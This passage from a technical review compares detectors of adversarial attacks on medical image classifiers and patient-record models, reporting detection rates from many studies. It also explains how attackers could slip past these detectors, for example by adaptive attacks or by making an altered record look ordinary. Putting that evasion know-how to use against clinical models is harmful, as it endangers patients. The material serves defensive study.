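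Sastry and Oore describe the response at each layer by how strongly pairs of channels are active in the same places. For each pair, they multiply the two channels' values at each position and add the products. If one channel has the values 1 and 2 at two positions and another has 0 and 3, the sum is 1×0 + 2×3 = 6. A Gram matrix holds this sum for every pair of channels. They also compute versions in which they raise each value to a power of up to 10 before multiplying, then take the corresponding root of each sum, which gives more weight to the strongest responses.

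The detector first records the smallest and largest value of each entry among the training images that the network assigns to each class. A new image scores zero for an entry that falls within the range for its predicted class. If the entry falls outside the range, the score is its distance from the nearest limit, as a fraction of that limit. For a range of 2 to 10, a value of 12 scores 0.2 and a value of 1 scores 0.5. The detector adds up the scores within each layer, divides by that layer's average total on held-out legitimate images, and sums the results over the layers. The threshold is the value that 95% of legitimate images stay below.

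None of this requires abnormal examples, but the most extreme training images set the limits, so a few odd ones can widen the range of images the detector accepts.

Most clinical tests of the Gram matrix score have used natural shifts, so they give little evidence of how well it would detect an attack on a clinical model. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) compared it with Mahalanobis distance on models for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. When the skin model was given faces or everyday photographs, both scores had AUROCs above 98%. On a second collection of skin lesions, Gram matrices reached 81% and Mahalanobis distance 58%. On lung sounds from a different stethoscope, Gram matrices reached 84% and Mahalanobis distance 86%. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection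 in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) found an adapted version competitive on skin images, though in most cases no better than the alternatives.

### Near-perfect detection on three kinds of image

The most encouraging results come from Ma and colleagues, whose preprint later appeared in *Pattern Recognition*. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma, the same three tasks that Finlayson and colleagues used. Their attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255, or one brightness level, which is about a fifth of what Finlayson and colleagues had allowed. Before the attacks, the classifiers were right on 91.0% of retinal photographs, 94.0% of chest X-rays and 87.6% of skin images.

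| Images | Attack | Classifier accuracy after attack | Kernel density AUROC | LID AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | FGSM | 1.2% | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| Retina | BIM | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Retina | PGD | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Retina | CW | 0.04% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Chest X-ray | FGSM | 1.9% | 99.3% | 78.4% |
| Chest X-ray | BIM | 0.0% | 100.0% | 96.9% |
| Chest X-ray | PGD | 0.0% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
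| Chest X-ray | CW | 0.0% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Skin | FGSM | 30.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% |
| Skin | BIM | 0.2% | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| Skin | PGD | 0.4% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Skin | CW | 0.2% | 100.0% | 95.9% |

The attacks almost always succeed, except for FGSM on skin images, and kernel density almost always detects them. LID detects the three stronger attacks well but does much worse on FGSM. Ma and colleagues also trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) directly on the features, without measuring distance or density, and its AUROC was at least 98.6% in every test. They report that on everyday photographs, detectors of these kinds often score below 80% on some of the same attacks.

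These figures come from limited tests. The skin test set had only 107 images. The chest X-ray classifier had an accuracy of 94% but an AUROC of only 61% on unattacked images, presumably because most of the X-rays showed no disease, so predicting no disease was usually correct. A better diagnostic model might produce different features. The tests also used only standard white-box attacks.

The main reservation is that Ma and colleagues trained each detector in the table on examples of the same attack it was tested on. They split the test images into two parts, attacked both, trained a detector on the first part and tested it on the second.

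They tried to address this by training a detector on the features of FGSM or PGD inputs and testing it on the other three attacks. The AUROC was 100% in every case. But they trained on attacked versions of all the images and then tested on differently attacked versions of the same images, so every legitimate image in the test was also in the training data. That could explain why, on skin images, a detector trained on PGD detected FGSM better (100%) than one trained on FGSM itself (98.65%). The test is better evidence that the attacks leave similar traces than that a detector would catch a new attack on new patients' images.

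### The exception on malaria cells

Ma and colleagues did not test DeepFool, the attack that Mahalanobis distance detected least reliably in the malaria study by Uwimana and Senanayake. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate for both of their networks and both of the scores they compared.

| Attack | Mahalanobis, VGG-19 | Mahalanobis, ResNet-18 | LID, VGG-19 | LID, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
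| FGSM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| BIM | 100.0% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| CW | 98.1% | 98.9% | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| DeepFool | 76.0% | 76.2% | 74.5% | 63.6% |

Mahalanobis distance misses about one in four DeepFool inputs with either network. LID does no better on these, and it also detects CW inputs poorly, unlike in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

The paper's AUROC rows are identical for the two networks, for both LID and Mahalanobis distance, so the detection rates are probably safer to use. The near-perfect FGSM result may also be partly due to the size of the changes. The paper's sample pictures include FGSM changes as large as 0.3, enough to leave visible noise on the cells, and detecting those does not show that a detector can catch a change of 1/255.

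Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) made a more recent comparison on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, they report that Mahalanobis distance did well against typical white-box attacks but was less accurate than their own method and raised more false alarms. They give no figures for Mahalanobis distance, so the size of the gap is unknown.

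### What the detectors learned from attack examples

The appeal of OOD detection was that it should need only legitimate data. Most of the detectors above don't meet that condition. The distances and densities come from legitimate images, but some later step usually involves attack examples:

| Detector | Fitted on attack examples? |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Lee and colleagues | Yes: layer weights and size of the nudge |
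| Mahalanobis, Uwimana and Senanayake | Apparently: layer weights |
| Kernel density, LID and raw features, Ma and colleagues | Yes: the final classifier, on the same attack as in the test |
| Mahalanobis, Park and colleagues | Yes, though only the size of the nudge, with FGSM |
| Gram matrices, Sastry and Oore | No |

Uwimana and Senanayake don't say what was in their validation set, but they weighted the layers by logistic regression, which needs examples of both groups.

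Even a detector that uses a single number, such as kernel density, has to learn whether high or low values are suspicious, and it can get this badly wrong. Lee and colleagues tested a detector that combined kernel density with the model's confidence, using a DenseNet model on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC on BIM examples was 96.8% when they fitted it on BIM examples, but 3.1% when they fitted it on FGSM examples.

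In the second case, the detector rated nearly every BIM input as more normal than the legitimate images. This is probably because a single FGSM step tends to leave an image in a sparse region where the network is unsure, while BIM's repeated steps move it well inside the wrong class, where the network is very confident. The combined score separated both attacks from legitimate images, but in opposite directions. Mahalanobis distance was much steadier and still reached 99.5% on BIM with the same network when fitted on FGSM.

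The sensible check for a defender is to fit the detector without examples of one attack, then test it on that attack using patients who are not in the fitting data.

### Why standard attacks stand out

Ma and colleagues think attacked medical images are easy to detect partly because the network's task is simple. They argue that a large network trained on one kind of medical image responds in only a small part of its feature maps, so any distortion elsewhere stands out. They also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the network's answer. When they attacked a photograph of a cat, the most influential region moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

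Yao, He and colleagues (2023) offer a mathematical reason in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*. If a classifier has two classes, 0 for healthy and 1 for diseased, an attacker who wants a healthy patient's image classified as diseased tries to reduce the loss J = −log p₁, where p₁ is the probability the model assigns to "diseased". The attack uses the gradient of J, which describes how J responds to small changes.

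The features at the last inner layer affect J only through the two logits. Write f_i for feature i, and w_0i and w_1i for its weights in the logits of the two classes. Two facts are enough:

- When the logit of class 0 rises slightly, J changes at the rate p₀. For class 1 the rate is p₁ − 1.
- When f_i rises slightly, the two logits change at the rates w_0i and w_1i.

By the chain rule,

∂J/∂f_i = p₀ w_0i + (p₁ − 1) w_1i

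The two probabilities add up to 1, so p₀ = 1 − p₁, and the expression simplifies to

∂J/∂f_i = (1 − p₁)(w_0i − w_1i)

The first factor is always positive. The second is the difference between two weights, which the attack can't change. So the gradient for each feature has the same sign for every image and at every step of the attack. Each step pushes features that count toward "diseased" up and features that count toward "healthy" down. The formula has no term that stops this once a feature reaches a value typical of diseased patients.

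The factor 1 − p₁ shrinks as the model's confidence rises, but it multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same positive number, which doesn't change the signs. Because BIM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, they keep taking full-sized steps after the diagnosis has changed, until they reach the limit on steps or perturbation size.

The two-feature example shows how this produces an outlier. Suppose that images of healthy patients average (−4, 0), and that the weights for "diseased" exceed those for "healthy" by 0.85 for the first feature and 0.10 for the second. An attack that changes the features in proportion to these differences raises the second by 1.0 when it raises the first by 8.5. This moves an average healthy image to (4.5, 1.0), the attacked image that the detector flagged. The first value is ordinary for a diseased patient. The second feature barely affects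 the diagnosis, but the attack still moves it to five standard deviations from its mean.

A real attacker changes pixels and can't move features freely, so Yao and colleagues checked whether the features behave as the formula suggests. In their tests, the features with the largest weight differences rose the most. On a retinal classifier, different attacks changed the features in similar ways, and so did successive steps of BIM. This would explain why a detector fitted on one iterative attack often works on another.

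The result is weaker with more than two classes, because the gradient for a feature is a sum over all the other classes. Its sign is certain to stay the same if the feature's weight for the attacker's target class is the largest or smallest of its weights. An attack still pushes those features in one direction, but other features may go up and down.

The derivation proves that the features move in a fixed direction, but not that they move far enough to look abnormal. DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary, so it often doesn't move them that far. The derivation also assumes that the attacker cares only about the diagnosis. An attacker who adds the detector's score to the loss gets a different gradient. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), for instance, Mahalanobis distance flagged all of a set of altered everyday photographs, none of which softmax confidence had caught.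 It flagged none of them once the attack took the detector into account.

### Choosing the layer

Yao and colleagues' argument concerns the last inner layer, and many detectors measure distance only there, which is often a poor choice for natural shifts. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured Mahalanobis distance after every operation in a network trained on chest X-rays. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they gave each class its own covariance matrix. They first added gray squares or white rings to the X-rays and found that the two shapes were easiest to detect at different depths. Layer weights that suited one shape made the detector worse at finding the other.

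Then they turned to real differences. They trained one set of networks on patients without pacemakers or other devices and tested whether the detector noticed pacemakers. They trained another set only on men and tested whether it noticed women. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet-18:

| Where they measured the distance | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Last inner layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Sum over layers | 64.5% | 64.3% |
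| Sum without the last inner layer | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best single layer, chosen in hindsight | 75.1% | 72.2% |

The last inner layer was barely better than guessing, and leaving it out of the sum improved the results. Anthony and Kamnitsas did not test attack inputs, though, and there is reason to expect these to behave differently, because a successful attack has to change the last inner layer, while a pacemaker that has no bearing on the diagnosis can leave it almost unchanged.

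Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, did include an attack. Their networks outlined tumors on brain MRI scans, and FGSM reduced the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one from 0.83 to 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. They took three scores designed for a single layer and compared each with a version averaged over all layers:

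| Score | FGSM AUROC, one layer | FGSM AUROC, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 89% | 95% |
| Prototypes (angle between the features and their usual average) | 42% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures (overall pattern of the feature map) | 77% | 69% |

Averaging helped two of the scores and hurt the third, although it improved all three over the full set of 20 kinds of abnormal scan. A separate method, FRODO, fits a normal distribution at every convolutional layer and averages the Mahalanobis distances. It was fitted only on legitimate scans and detected the FGSM scans with an AUROC of 100%. That is a good result, but FGSM is the easiest of the usual attacks to detect with this kind of score, so the test would be worth repeating with DeepFool.

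FRODO's AUROC over all the abnormal scans also depended on the design of the underlying network. It was 95% with one standard design and 86% with another. Lambert and colleagues suspect that some designs produce similar features for normal and abnormal images. A defender who replaces the clinical model should therefore test the detector again, even if the new model is just as accurate.

Other work also finds that no fixed layer is reliable. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* reports large differences between layers on four of its six test sets. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that in models that process medical images and text together, the final layer was also not the best, and the most useful depth varied with the type of image. It therefore selects the combination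 of layers whose scores on legitimate images have the lowest entropy, a measure of how spread out the scores are, which requires no abnormal examples.

When scores from several layers are added together, a layer with more channels can dominate the total because it tends to produce larger distances. Hong and colleagues describe correcting for this by dividing each layer's score by its number of channels. Anthony and Kamnitsas instead subtract the average score on the training images and divide by the standard deviation.

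They also tried keeping the layers separate by dividing the network into four sections, giving each its own detector, and flagging an image if any detector classified it as abnormal. On the pacemaker and women tasks combined, this was right 71.4% of the time, with normal and abnormal images counting equally, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They had tuned the four thresholds on the same two tasks, so the 71.4% is an upper limit.

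Using several detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. As *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024) points out, if each of m independent detectors has a false alarm rate of α, the chance that at least one of them flags a legitimate image is 1 − (1 − α)^m. Four detectors at 5% each would flag 18.5% of legitimate images, and twenty would flag 64%. Detectors on layers of the same network are not independent, so the real increase is usually smaller. A defender can keep the combined rate of four detectors at or below 5%, however much their false alarms overlap, by setting each one to 1.25%, but each will then miss more attacks.

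## Other ways to flag an attacked image

A detector based on feature distance needs access to the clinical model's inner layers, which the vendor of a commercial product may not provide. It is also weakest against DeepFool. The alternatives use the model's output, try to reconstruct the image, test whether the diagnosis changes when the image is altered, or are trained on examples of attacks.

### Scores from the model's output

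The detectors that need the least extra computation, such as softmax confidence, use numbers that the model already computes. With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the difference between the logits. An image with logits of 2 and 0 gets a confidence of 88%, and so does an image with logits of 12 and 10, although the network responded much more strongly to the second image.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. If z_k is the logit for class k, the energy of an image is

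E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy is −2.1 for the first image and −12.1 for the second. A higher energy means a more abnormal image, because networks tend to respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with thresholds set to pass 95% of legitimate images, the share of out-of-distribution images that also passed was 18 percentage points lower with energy than with softmax confidence.

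ODIN (out-of-distribution detector for neural networks) still uses softmax confidence but makes two changes, summarized in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (2022). It nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the model's confidence, an idea that Lee and colleagues borrowed for their Mahalanobis detector. It also divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, which makes differences between very confident predictions easier to see. For example, a gap of 10 between two logits gives a confidence of 99.995%, but a temperature of 10 lowers this to 73%. Uwimana and Senanayake point out that ODIN is meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs, not attacks.

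These refinements don't help if the attack itself produces high confidence. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 OOD detectors against standard attacks on everyday photographs. These are the AUROCs for the three output scores, on a small network trained on CIFAR-10 and a larger one trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes:

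| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet-1K, PGD | ImageNet-1K, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.6% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 60.8% |
| ODIN | 33.3% | 84.0% | 0.9% | 65.5% |
| Energy | 39.6% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 63.8% |

An AUROC of 0.1% means almost every attack input scored as more normal than almost every legitimate photograph. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's logit after the prediction has changed, which lowers the energy. DeepFool stops at the decision boundary, where the model is unsure, so the same scores have a reasonable chance of detecting it. Mahalanobis distance had the opposite pattern on ImageNet-1K, with an AUROC of 99.95% for PGD and 49.2% for DeepFool.

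A defender could flag images whose energy is too low as well as those whose energy is too high. That would catch PGD in its usual form, but an attacker could pass both limits by stopping the attack when the model is about as confident as it is on an ordinary patient's image.

Output scores may work better for segmentation models than for diagnostic classifiers, because segmentation models classify every pixel and so give the detector thousands of predictions per image rather than a few. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses the entropy of these predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, and reports average detection accuracies of up to 100%.

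### Redrawing the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. If it is trained only on legitimate images, it should rebuild those well and others badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the detection score. This error is usually the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, a 2026 survey, this method is one of the oldest ways to find lesions without labeled examples. It suits medical images because normal anatomy varies relatively little.

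*Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging* (2020) applied the idea to attacks on medical segmentation models, using a more complex network on the premise that simple autoencoders only work on small images. The method needs neither attack examples nor access to the clinical model, which is an advantage over most feature-based detectors.

An attacker's changes can be too small to stand out from the autoencoder's normal error. Suppose an autoencoder typically reproduces a legitimate X-ray with an error of 5 brightness levels per pixel. An attacker shifts every pixel by one level, or 1/255 of the range, and the autoencoder removes the shift completely. If the shifts are unrelated to the autoencoder's usual errors, the squares of the two add up, and the error rises from 5 to √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1. The errors on two legitimate X-rays could easily differ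 by more than that.

Results on natural images are no more encouraging. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that MagNet, an early autoencoder detector, caught 100% of FGSM inputs at a perturbation size of 32, apparently in brightness levels, but only 3% at 16. Even 16 levels is sixteen times the largest change that Ma and colleagues allowed on medical images.

Improving the autoencoder reduces the errors that hide a small attack. But according to *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024), better autoencoders also reconstruct anomalies more accurately, so they may copy the attack into the reconstruction. Reconstruction error alone is therefore a doubtful defense against changes of 1/255, though it should still be high for patches and irrelevant images.

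*A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks*, published in 2026, warns that harmless changes, such as device updates and new operating conditions, can also produce large reconstruction errors. In a hospital, a new scanner could have the same effect.

Diffusion models redraw images more convincingly, by adding noise to a scan and then removing it step by step. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, note that these models can also redraw anomalies faithfully and that the many steps take time.

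Their own method adds noise to the image in five steps, without redrawing it. At each step, the network estimates the direction back toward more probable images. The detector computes a score from the size of these estimates and how they change between steps, then compares it with scores from legitimate images. This took 55 milliseconds per image on a high-end processor, compared with 940 for a method that redraws the image.

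The faster method was also more accurate on average. Its AUROC was 83.3% on classes left out of the training data and 93.7% on other types of medical image, compared with 75.8% and 77.4% for redrawing. Abdi and colleagues did not test attacked images, and the noise that both methods add could easily hide a change of 1/255.

Some researchers use the same models to clean images rather than flag them. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, passed attacked chest X-rays through an autoencoder before diagnosis. PGD had lowered accuracy by up to 67%, and cleaning raised it by up to 16%, so much of the damage remained. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) reports much better protection on everyday photographs, even against attacks designed to get past the defense, but its cleaning is too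 slow for real-time use. Cleaning also doesn't report attacks, so a hospital that relies on it may never learn that someone is attacking its model.

### Disturbing the image and checking the diagnosis

An autoencoder that fails to notice a small attack may still remove enough of it to change the diagnosis back. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues turned this into a second detection score. They run the classifier on the original image and on the autoencoder's version, and measure how far apart the two predictions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

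KL = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the probability of class k for the original image and q_k is the probability of the same class for the reconstruction. If the probability of disease goes from 95% to 93%, the divergence is 0.003. If it goes from 99% to 10%, the divergence is 2.2. The detector learns from legitimate images which combinations of divergence and reconstruction error are normal, then looks for unusual ones. Large changes to an image should increase the reconstruction error, while small ones should show up as a difference between the two predictions.

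Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska dispense with the autoencoder and use random noise. Their detector works like this:

1. Run the clinical model on the image and record the predicted probability of disease.
2. Add a small random amount to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Run the model again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are eight noisy results, and take the median.
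4. Flag the image if the prediction has moved by more than a threshold θ.

The threshold θ is twice the standard deviation of the changes in predicted probability seen on legitimate images. If that standard deviation is 0.04, for example, θ is 0.08. An image whose probability of disease goes from 0.97 to 0.94 passes, while one that goes from 0.90 to 0.25 is flagged.

Undoing an attack with random noise must depend on the network being non-linear, so that the attacked image sits in a small region of inputs that the network gets wrong and a random step is likely to lead out of it. In a purely linear model with weights w, an attack δ shifts the logit by w · δ, and noise η adds w · η, which averages out to zero, so the attack's effect would survive. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that noise of this size is large compared with the attacker's changes but small compared with the image.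 That can't be the whole explanation, because it could be equally true of a linear model.

They tested the method on children's chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, brain MRI scans with and without tumors, and retinal photographs with and without disease. For each dataset they adapted three pretrained networks, including one vision transformer (ViT-B16), and attacked them with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. The first three attacks had budgets between 0.001 and 0.01. The table gives detection rates and false alarm rates, averaged over the four attacks:

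| Network | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1%, 2.5% | 97.9%, 2.2% | 93.0%, 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3%, 3.7% | 98.1%, 1.8% | 93.7%, 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2%, 4.0% | 94.1%, 2.2% | 89.0%, 2.3% |

Overall, the detector caught 94.8% of attack inputs with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. Individual detection rates ranged from 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs, to the 99.8% quoted in the abstract. DeepFool was no harder to detect than the other attacks, with an average detection rate of 95.4%. This is the most interesting result for a defender because DeepFool is the attack that feature distance tends to miss.

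The way they ran the attacks may explain part of this success. Every attack stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, which left the image close to the decision boundary, where a little noise can restore the original prediction. An attack that continued until the model gave the wrong class a high probability might be harder to catch. They also appear to have chosen the noise level of 0.03 on the same images they used to measure performance, which would make the results somewhat optimistic. The best level for DeepFool alone was 0.01.

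The main test included only images that the model had classified correctly and attacks that had succeeded. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since they do no harm, but in a clinic the detector would also see images that the model misclassifies. One network, ResNet50V2, was also tested on all 624 chest X-ray test images, with a threshold chosen by hand. The detection rate fell to 86.1%, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%.

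Most of that drop comes from 67 images that the model had already misclassified before the attack, so the attacker had little to do. Among the 557 images that the model had originally classified correctly, the detection rate was still 93.8%, even with failed attacks included.

A bigger problem is the claim that no one can craft an adaptive attack against the method. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reason that noise destroys information and that a noise-resistant attack is hard to make, but they did not try to make one. An attacker could add random noise at every step of the attack and keep only changes that work on most of the noisy copies. Until someone tests such an attack, the 94.8% applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

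Other kinds of attack may also withstand noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that their method is weaker against patches, though they expect a radiologist to notice these. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes a subtler attack that uses a diffusion model to generate the adversarial images. The changes can form coherent structures and textures instead of a separate layer of noise.

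### Stability compared with familiarity

An OOD score measures how unlike the training data an image is. The noise test measures how easily added noise changes the model's prediction, and it uses legitimate images only to set the threshold. The two methods can therefore give different results. If a model confidently classifies a holiday photograph as "healthy" and its prediction doesn't change under noise, the photograph will pass the noise test, though any decent OOD detector would flag it. An ordinary retinal photograph on the border between two grades may fail the noise test because the diagnosis is uncertain.

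The noise test would probably also miss a convincing fake tumor, since the model's response to it should be as stable as its response to a real one. But images from a new scanner shouldn't set off the test unless they make the diagnosis less stable, so a hospital that changes its equipment often could get fewer false alarms than with an OOD score.

A defender can also run the same image through a second model and compare the answers. Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System*, checked a neural network's answer against a random forest, whose accuracy hardly changed under attacks aimed at the network. On photographs in 100 classes, they flagged an image if the network's answer was missing from the forest's list of most likely classes. That list had to be 22 classes long to include the correct class as often as the network's single answer was correct.

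With only two possible diagnoses, a longer list is useless because it would contain both, so the forest must give a single diagnosis and be nearly as accurate as the network. If the network is right for 90% of legitimate patients and the forest for 80%, they will disagree on 10% to 30% of those patients, and every disagreement is a false alarm. The tests also assumed that the attacker did not know how the detector worked.

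### Detectors trained on attacks

A defender can train a second model to recognize attacked images. This model learns what particular attacks look like instead of what normal images look like, so it is not strictly an OOD detector. It is still a useful comparison, because a defender who can generate attacked images has no reason to prefer an OOD detector that performs worse.

In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) compared five trained detectors on cancer images. They used 2,600 lung nodules from 1,018 CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from the mammograms of 1,566 patients, and 4,000 brain lesions from the MRI scans of 831 patients. For each dataset they trained a VGG16 network to recognize cancer, with an accuracy of 75.4% on CT, 76.4% on mammograms and 92.4% on MRI.

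PGD with a budget of 0.004, about 1/255, reduced these figures to 25.6%, 23.9% and 7.7%. Each is close to the model's original error rate. The attack probably reversed almost every answer, including the wrong ones, which then counted as correct.

Two of the detectors, a ResNet and a DenseNet, took the image itself as input. The other three were simpler classifiers that used features from a DenseNet. All five were trained on BIM inputs. The table shows the share of images they classified correctly as legitimate or attacked when the attacked images were new BIM inputs at budgets of 0.004 and 0.008. Guessing would give about 50%.

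| Detector | CT, 0.004 / 0.008 | Mammogram, 0.004 / 0.008 | MRI, 0.004 / 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.2% / 99.3% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 85.8% / 88.4% |
| DenseNet | 98.4% / 99.1% | 98.7% / 100.0% | 75.8% / 91.7% |
| Logistic regression | 87.6% / 92.3% | 69.8% / 83.0% | 87.0% / 95.3% |
| Support vector machine | 86.9% / 91.4% | 68.7% / 80.6% | 81.3% / 84.1% |
| Random forest | 81.2% / 89.1% | 61.7% / 75.9% | 70.9% / 97.9% |

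Smaller changes were harder to detect, and accuracy fell further for changes below 0.004. Training on smaller attacks helped up to a point, but if the changes were too small, the detectors could not learn to recognize them. Joel and colleagues are somewhat reassured that small changes also fool the clinical model less often. That holds on average for the attacks they tested, but they did not test DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image.

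Joel and colleagues' weak random forest results seem to contradict those of Ma and colleagues, whose random forest had an AUROC of at least 98.6% on medical images at a similar perturbation size. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but the source of the features may matter more. Ma and colleagues took features from the network under attack, and the attack has to change those to succeed. Joel and colleagues took theirs from a separate DenseNet, and the attack may change them much less.

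They also asked whether detection improves the final diagnosis. On an even mix of legitimate and BIM images at 0.004, they removed whatever the ResNet detector flagged and counted each legitimate image removed by mistake as an error. They compared this with adversarial training, which adds attack inputs to the clinical model's own training data:

| Images | No defense | Detection | Adversarial training | Both |
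|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammogram | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

Detection was clearly better than adversarial training on mammograms and clearly worse on MRI. Combining the two was best only on CT, and by a small margin, so a hospital would have to test the options on its own images.

A newer trained detector did less well on small changes. In *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Chahid, Chahid and colleagues (2026) used 14,410 X-rays and combined a neural network with a random forest. The forest examined statistics of the raw image, such as its roughness and frequency distribution. Against PGD, the AUROC was 86.3% at a budget of 0.003 and 91.9% at 0.006. The neural network alone reached 84.2% and 90.1%, so the added statistics helped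 only slightly. Chahid and colleagues left testing against attackers who know about the detector to future work.

### What each approach needs

A hospital that sees only a product's predictions can't compute feature distances, but it can use several of these methods. The table assumes the clinical model has already run once.

| Approach | Access to the clinical model | Attack examples | Extra computation per image |
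|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance, for comparison | Inner features | Usually, to weight the layers | Small |
| Softmax confidence | Predicted probabilities | No | Almost none |
| Energy | Logits | No | Almost none |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients | Not to compute the score, but abnormal examples help in tuning it | A gradient and a second run of the model |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | None | No | One run of the autoencoder |
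| Autoencoder, change in prediction | Predicted probabilities | No | One run of the autoencoder and one of the model |
| Diffusion model, redrawing | None | No | About 100 runs of a large network |
| Diffusion model, noise steps only | None | No | Five runs of a large network |
| Random noise | Predicted probabilities | Not for the threshold, but used to choose the noise level | Eight runs of the model |
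| Second, non-neural model | Predicted class | No | One run of a small model |
| Trained detector | None in use, but full access or a substitute model to make the examples | Yes | One run of the detector |

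## Fitting a detector to patient records

Models that work on patient records take a table of lab values, vital signs and diagnosis codes and predict events such as a death in intensive care or a future diagnosis of heart failure. Many are neural networks with features and logits, so a defender can compute most of the scores used for images. A small change is harder to define for records than for images. One brightness level means the same thing in every pixel, but a change of 1 is trivial for a heart rate, serious for potassium and meaningless for a diagnosis code.

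### Small changes in a table

A radiologist can look at an X-ray and check for visible tampering, but nobody can judge a table of 900 numbers that way. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, therefore define seven properties of a change that would go unnoticed:

| Property | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Keep the altered record close to the original |
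| Sparsity | Change few fields |
| Deviation | Change fields in ways that match how they naturally vary together |
| Sensitivity | Avoid fields that hardly vary between patients |
| Immutability | Leave fixed facts alone, such as genetic data |
| Feasibility | Stay within possible values, so no age of 200 |
| Interdependency | Keep related fields consistent, such as age and age group |

*Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that attacks on only a few fields tend to need larger changes, and that altering a recent measurement may affect the prediction more than altering an old one.

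Records also have gaps, because doctors order only the tests they think a patient needs. Software often fills a gap with an average value. Deleting a high potassium result may therefore help an attacker as much as replacing it with a normal one, and it doesn't require inventing a number.

### A normal potassium value in the wrong record

Suppose potassium averages 4.2 mmol/L in the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A patient with failing kidneys has a potassium of 5.4, two standard deviations above average, and an attacker changes it to 4.2. No check on potassium alone can detect the change, because the new value is exactly average.

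Whether another score reacts depends on the rest of the record. For two fields that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, is also two standard deviations above average, and its correlation with potassium is 0.3. The distance is 6.2 for the true record and 4.4 for the altered one. With the usual cut-off of 5.99, the detector flags the true record but not the altered one, because the attacker has made an unusually sick patient look more ordinary.

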